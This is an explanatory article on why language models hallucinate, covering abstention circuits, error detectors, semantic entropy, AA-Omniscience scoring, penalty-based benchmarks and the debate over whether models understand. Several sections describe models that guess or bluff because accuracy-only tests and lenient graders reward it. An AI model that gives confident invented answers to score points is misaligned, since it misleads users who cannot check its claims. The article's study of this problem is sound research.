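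Kazei also looked for a feature specific to invented answers and found none. This model seems to invent an answer by running its usual answering process without the fact. He could make almost any invented answer begin like a refusal by pushing the model's internal activity in one direction, but only about a third of these openings led to a real refusal. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its internal activity, led to a real refusal just as often. The direction seems to control how an answer begins more than whether the model admits ignorance.

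Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families. They compared the highest score of any word that could start an answer with the highest score of any word that could start an abstention, such as "Unsure":

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A positive margin means the model will probably answer. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour answering tended to act early, while those that favour abstaining acted mostly in the last fifth of the layers and were often too weak to reverse the result. Even when the researchers amplified the abstaining parts a thousandfold, the models still answered some of the unanswerable questions.

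This is almost the reverse of the order in Claude, where the tendency to decline comes first and familiarity removes it. But the two studies used different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues gave their models questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the answer, so a familiar name was not the main difficulty. The models' post-training also differed, which may matter more. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the internal activity of a small Llama model predicted its errors much better than Qwen's did. This compares only a few models, which differ in many other ways.

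Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that a model's refusals for lack of knowledge share some mechanisms with its other refusals. They compared a model's activity on pairs of questions such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*. Adding the average difference to the model's activity made it abstain more often, and subtracting the difference made it abstain less often. The same change also affected its responses to ambiguous questions and harmful requests. A feature that makes a model decline therefore does not necessarily show that the model has detected a missing fact.

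### Predicting errors from internal activity

A developer could use a model's internal signals to warn users about an answer or withhold it. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as "remains under investigation" in a report about the cause of a fire.

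Such results can overstate what the internal activity adds, because some questions are obviously harder than others. Kazei compared a classifier that used Qwen's internal activity with classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its wording and expected difficulty. The first was only 2.4 percentage points better at predicting whether an answer would be correct, a difference within the normal variation between tests.

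A detector may also fail on new material, as the title of *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) states. The detector that Nguyen and colleagues trained did better. On two sets of questions not used in its training, it was more accurate than the margin alone in all 24 comparisons, although on the harder set it was right only 73–80% of the time.

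On the original questions, the detector reduced the share of answerable questions that the models would wrongly decline from 32% to 13%. It did less to prevent hallucinations. If half the questions were unanswerable, which fits the reported averages, the models would still have answered about 25% of those with the detector, compared with 30% without it.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another method needs no access to the network. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford proposed asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies. A program groups answers that imply each other, so "Basketball" and "He played basketball" count as the same. If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

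H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where Σ means the sum over the groups. If every answer means the same thing, H is 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so each has a share of one-third and H is about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers.

How well this works depends on what it has to detect:

| Method | What it had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of activity (Brzezinka) | Famous and invented names | 0.95–1.00 |
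| Semantic entropy (Brzezinka) | Famous and invented names | 0.71–0.83 |
| Trained classifier on internal activity (Brzezinka) | Right and wrong answers about famous athletes | up to 0.93 |
| Semantic entropy (Brzezinka) | Right and wrong answers about famous athletes | up to 0.87 |
| Trained detector (Nguyen and colleagues) | Answerable and unanswerable questions | 0.81–0.91 |
| Semantic entropy (Nguyen and colleagues) | Answerable and unanswerable questions | 0.42–0.60 |

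The figures 0.93 and 0.87 are the best results from several models and grading rules, and the other results were less consistent. Brzezinka also needed five times as much computation for semantic entropy, because each model had to answer five times.

The results in the last row are poor partly because semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. If a model correctly answers "I don't know" five times, all five answers mean the same thing and the entropy is 0, just as it is for five correct answers to an answerable question. Semantic entropy therefore can't separate answerable from unanswerable questions when a model reliably declines the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues had also trained their own detector on labelled questions of the same kinds as those in the test.

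Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work. If Claude wrongly attributed the same ImageNet paper to Karpathy every time, the entropy would be 0. A check for unfamiliar names would miss the error too, because Karpathy's name is familiar.

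## How often models guess, and how tests reward it

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed how a model can come to guess, but didn't measure how often models guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and their colleagues at the company describe the test's first version in *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

### What the test measures

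The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For one question, the model has to name the case on remoteness of damage in contract law that the Privy Council (a British court of appeal) decided in 2020. The model can't search for the answer. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

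A second model then grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in a particular unit, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply saying that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. The grader uses this category only when a reply contains no answer, so "I'm not sure, but perhaps 28.0" would presumably count as incorrect, even though the guess isn't presented as fact.

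If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main results are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or getting partway there. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

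| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 36 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 10% |
| Share of its answers that are false | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| Net score | 24 | 56 |

Model A has a hallucination rate of 90%, but well under half of its answers are false. The rate can rise even when a model makes no more errors. A model with 50 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it will have 70 correct answers, the same 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions, and its rate will rise to 83%.

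In the first results, from November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were the most accurate models, both at 39%, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all the questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 49%. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

### The figures for late 2026

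Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

The table below gives the rates for leading models that autumn. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The 59% comes from Artificial Analysis's November announcement about GPT-6.2 Astra, the 50% and 11% from its late-October announcement about Gemini 4 Carbon, and the rest from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its results page for the new version.

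| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | at most 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | about 57% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | at most 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | at most 68% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | at most 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | at most 66% |

The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67. The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

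The other accuracies are upper limits inferred from the ranking. Fable 5.2 took the top three places at different effort settings, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. If Gemini 4 Argon had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, its low rate would have put its net score above 64. This assumes that all the rates come from the new version and that the ranking included all these models.

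Fable 5.2 therefore guesses much more readily than the Gemini models when it lacks an answer, but it lacks an answer less often. About 13% of its answers are false. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible might choose it, but someone who can't check them might prefer Gemini 4 Argon.

Reasoning-effort settings make small differences between models hard to interpret. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was almost three times as high at high effort as at medium effort. With more reasoning, a model may find a candidate answer and state it when it would otherwise have abstained. But Fable 5.2's rate stayed between 57% and 59% at its three highest settings.

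OpenAI's rate had fallen sharply before the test changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November was 59%, which could reflect either a worse model or the new questions.

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same afternoon. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the previous model from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

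Rates of 2% and 51% can both be right if they have different denominators. Suppose a model answers 96% of ordinary questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. It makes a false statement on 2% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is 50% by Artificial Analysis's formula, which counts only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Neither number measures how often the model will be wrong on a user's own questions, which may be much easier or harder than those in the test.

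### Why a guess costs nothing

Base models guess because of the statistics of rare facts, but post-training could teach them to stop. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because most tests score an answer as either right or wrong. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a chance *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average (1/365 for a random guess at a birthday), which is more than "I don't know" earns unless the guess is certain to be wrong.

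Two of OpenAI's small models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate, by Artificial Analysis's formula, is 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

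Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common such scoring is. The tests included SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real chat messages on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

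Some of the tests also rely on language models to decide whether an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. A model can therefore score points with a bluff that has no chance of being right.

Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still scores better on average than admitting that the search failed. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while developers compete mainly on accuracy.

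### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school examinations do, and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. This is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test's designer sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

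*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. The 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

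A designer can get the same effect by giving *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues think is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and the newer part of the proposal is telling the model what the penalty is. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses will each do well under some scoring rules and badly under others, and developers can argue about which rule is fair. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under all of the rules, by guessing when there is no penalty for errors and abstaining when the penalty is high.

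AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. Artificial Analysis includes the test in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on it counts for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for 5%. A widely used ranking therefore already rewards abstaining, though only slightly.

Under that formula, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly, because its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions it didn't get right. Fable 5.2 answered about 79% of the questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, and the other 9% were unanswered or partially correct. It earns 7.9 of the 10 points for accuracy and 2.14 of the 5 for not guessing, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, its accuracy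 would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and its total would fall to 10.00. The net score avoids this problem because it subtracts a flat penalty for each wrong answer.

Other tests have begun to penalise falsehoods too. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test by the company Harvey gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule rewards leaving out a doubtful citation, but not declining the whole task.

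### An experiment with stated penalties

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods for reducing hallucination look worthwhile. They used SimpleQA and a check in which a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows scores out of 100 without the check and then with it. The last column is for prompts that stated the scoring rule.

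| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

Stating the rule raised the net scores even without the check, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. The models could therefore distinguish their doubtful answers from the others to some extent, but they didn't use this ability until the prompt stated the rule. At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

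Kalai and colleagues also report that accuracy improved slightly when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but they used a different check there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That result shows that a second attempt helps, but it doesn't show that the same method succeeds under every stated rule.

The experiment changed the prompts, not the training. It supports the claim that scoring by accuracy makes a useful method look bad, but it can't show that developers would build more cautious models if the leaderboards changed.

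### Whether the tests are to blame

The large developers compete on much the same tests, yet their models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In the experiment, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. Without the check or a stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 28% of the questions and declined about 1%, while Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on 30% and declined 33%. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their hallucination rates were about 97% and 48%. The tests may encourage guessing, but each company's training choices evidently matter too.

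Those choices can also change. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% suggests that Google has since trained its models to abstain more, though the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is rough because AA-Omniscience has different questions and tells models to abstain when unsure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a company from releasing a more cautious model.

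Models may also guess because people prefer to get an answer. In post-training, a rater who can't check a fact may prefer a specific date to "I don't know". If so, models would keep guessing even if every leaderboard changed its scoring. Kalai and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of the tests.

Users don't all want the same confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Someone trying to remember a film's name may welcome a guess with a 20% chance of being right, since it takes seconds to check. A stated threshold would let a model serve both kinds of user, but people rarely include one in their questions. The model then has to infer how much an error would matter, which a test with stated penalties doesn't measure.

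A model can also abstain too much. One that declined every question in the first version of AA-Omniscience would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models. On a later results page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that abstains often can still be useful as an assistant if it does so reliably, because it can search for the answer instead. Jackson and colleagues suggest this role for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had only 16% accuracy but a 26% hallucination rate.

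A cautious model withholds little useful information if it abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA test with GPT-5-mini and told it to make its best guess every time. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By abstaining, the model had therefore missed about one correct answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided, which most people would consider worthwhile.

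When given the same instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini knew at least as much. GPT-5-mini had originally ranked lower on accuracy because it was less willing to guess.

### Rewarding calibrated answers in training

Developers already train models to abstain, but the gains can be narrow or short-lived, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5 and its successors showed.

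A developer could use Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning, but a large penalty early in training could teach the model to decline every question. Suppose a model is right about 10% of the questions in its training set and can't yet tell which ones. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing scores an average of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, so the model does best by declining everything. It then gives no correct answers for the training to reinforce. A developer could avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves.

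Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed such a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which Kalai and colleagues cite. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the square of the difference between *q* and that result. If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

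*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 points on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. The first term, *p*², still rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

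A model trained in this way doesn't have to abstain when it is unsure, because it can answer and report low confidence. An application could then hide answers with less than 75% confidence from one user and show them to another with a warning. Exact percentages quickly become awkward in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." If the model has never seen the birthday, "I don't know" gives the user the same information.

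## Whether hallucination shows a lack of understanding

If a model guesses because guesses score well, better training can change that. Many people draw a larger conclusion from the same errors, which is that the model never understood anything. Their argument usually has three premises:

1. Models learn only statistical regularities in their training data.
2. Statistical regularities cannot amount to concepts.
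3. Confident, absurd errors reveal that the concepts are missing.

### Word associations against stated facts

In one sense, base models learn only regularities, because pretraining rewards them only for predicting text. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better models imitate human language, the more readily people say that the models "know" or "believe" things. He recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how the systems work. A model may give "Burundi" a high probability after the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but in his view this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

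Shanahan's advice is about language and doesn't limit which regularities a network can learn. Some regularities are shallow, such as the link between short distances and walking, and others are deep, such as the rules of a game. The argument holds only if models learn just the shallow kind.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how often shallow associations determine a model's answer. They started with the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

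The researchers took common word associations from a public dataset of the words people think of when they read another word. They used GPT to turn these into everyday situations with two options, in which the tempting option breaks a condition stated in the prompt. In one, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk there without it. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. On 500 such questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

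A second test used 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, each followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist 699 times, but in about 424 of those cases it answered both questions correctly when asked about the decisive fact separately. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight set-ups made no errors. The models could evidently compare two people, but they often failed to use a relevant fact unless it was in the prompt.

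Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often each association appears in the training text. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the odds of the tempting answer over the correct one are at least roughly the ratio of the two associations' frequencies. If the tempting association were ten times as common, the model would be at least about ten times as likely to give the wrong answer as the correct one. But one assumption is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the result. Gemini's 96.4% accuracy on the everyday questions suggests that the rest of the prompt usually does change it.

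The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they didn't measure the frequencies. They checked whether models simply choose the more famous name, and found that errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Their results show that associations sometimes override stated facts, but a model that had learned only such associations would do much worse.

### The octopus on the cable

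*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the best-known defence of the claim that regularities cannot amount to concepts. Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, mainly what a speaker intends to communicate. For them, understanding an expression means working out that intention.

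Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A finds the reply meaningful only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with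 this!"

They argue that more text would not help, because people constantly find new things to talk about and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument assumes that the only alternative to grasping meaning is memorising pairs of messages and replies. A network that had learned a general method for producing good replies would not need to memorise them.

The argument also covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text, which is a narrower scope than many people who cite it suppose. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from other kinds of data, such as images, or texts that people have labelled to show how they relate to each other. They also concede that computer code may contain partial grounding, because programmers include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Present-day assistants have learned from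 images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the octopus is a poor model of them.

Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on false statements either. The octopus's reply in their thought experiment, "Cool idea, great job!", isn't a hallucination. They warn against confusing what a speaker means with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken. On their account, an octopus that had memorised every birthday in the world would still not understand the word "birthday".

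### A board that the network never saw

If text-like data can teach only form, a network trained only on lists of moves in a game should learn nothing about the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games. It received only the names of squares, such as "E3", without the rules or any description of the board.

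The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the numbers inside the network. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the probes were trained on an untrained network. However, a probe is itself a small neural network, so it might have worked out the board from a stored list of moves. To test this, the researchers changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors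 from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that can't occur in a real game.

Nanda and colleagues strengthened the result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". This coding suits the task because the same rule then applies to both players. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the finding against a baseline that places discs but never changes their colour. The simple probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network must be tracking the colour changes too.

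In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and again found that they had learned the board's layout. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of the models' single moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3–6%.

These are small networks playing a simple game, but language models provide related evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model writing a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before the model has written any of the second. So a model that predicts one word at a time can still represent words it might write later.

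### What the board experiments leave open

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that such networks organise what they learn around the board. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks briefly on a few examples. A network that organises what it learns around the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, even by different moves.

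They scored the networks on treating identical boards alike and on telling different boards apart, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. One with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. Three of the four other designs improved greatly on identical boards, but most got worse at telling different boards apart.

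When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves. It had kept what its training rewarded and lost some of the rest. This is compatible with the accurate probes, because a probe that is wrong on 1.7% of squares will get all 64 right only about a third of the time if its errors are independent.

The training games matter as well. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding about a network trained on championship games, of which there were far fewer. After one opening it predicted a move that it rejected after another opening, even though both led to the same board. Cao and colleagues themselves studied the network trained on random games, and found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% near the end. A program that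 always plays the network's top choice will almost never make an illegal move, but one that samples moves from these probabilities would make one about once in 14 moves near the end of the game.

The clearest case of a missing concept comes from physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then trained the network further to predict this force, but its answers implied a different law in each of five samples. In one sample, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The network had learned where planets go without learning about gravity, much as Johannes Kepler described their orbits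 accurately before Newton explained them.

Regularities can therefore amount to a usable internal model of a board, though not always the one a person would use. Whether to call the result understanding is partly a choice of words. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that language models build models of the world and, in a qualified sense, understand it. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts Ng's view if "understanding" means using an internal representation to make predictions within one domain, but argues that the phrase "world model" doesn't justify a broader claim.

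### A proof and a birthday

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

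Nobody had written such a proof before, so Claude can't have copied it. Familiar word associations would not have been enough either, because a single invalid step would have made the check fail. Supporters of the octopus argument could reply that Lean checks proofs by form alone, without any grasp of what a prime number is. The proof therefore doesn't refute their view of meaning, but it shows that a system that started by learning regularities in text can do far more than repeat them.

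The same kind of system still gets simple facts wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in the same month, gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions in AA-Omniscience. For a model without access to a source, giving someone's birthday can be harder than helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though a person who could help with the proof would find the birthday trivial to look up. A proof follows from definitions and earlier theorems, which the model can learn or read in the prompt, but a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, however well it reasons, because no other facts imply it.

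Proofs also allow a system to discard its mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid argument for one difficult step, and a program rejects every invalid attempt. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The other attempts may be full of confident errors, but they don't reach the finished proof. More attempts don't help a model guess a person's birthday, because all 365 dates look equally acceptable and no program can reject the wrong ones without already having the answer.

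### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater criticised language models in 2024 without relying on a theory of concepts. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech by someone who doesn't care what the truth is. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which is not. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and not to represent the world.

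This thesis applies to everything a model writes, so a correct birthday is as much bullshit as an invented one. If the three philosophers are right, a model's hallucinations are no better evidence that it lacks understanding than its true answers are.

Their description fits pretraining, where the penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, but it fits later training less well. When developers reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, the truth of each answer determines how the weights change. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise also depends on truth, since only a correct answer earns a point, although a false answer and "I don't know" score the same. A model trained in this way may not care about anything, but neither does a calculator. People don't call a calculator's answers bullshit, because its makers designed it to get them right.

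### Absurd errors in people

Ackermann and Emanuilov defend a version of the third premise. They argue that people can't believe Aristotle learned from Galileo, because the order of events is built into how people understand the world. In their view, a model has no such safeguard. They claim that a model often fails to connect coffee spilled on a remote control with a television that won't turn on, because few texts describe that chain of causes.

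But people also overlook things they know. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many who knew that the ark was Noah's didn't notice the mistake. This resembles Claude's errors about scientists whose details it could give separately, and nobody concludes from it that people lack a concept of Noah.

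People also invent explanations and believe them. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had.

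Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a more extreme case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. From a set of pictures, he chose a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The explanation was false, but he could not have invented it without knowing what chickens and shovels are.

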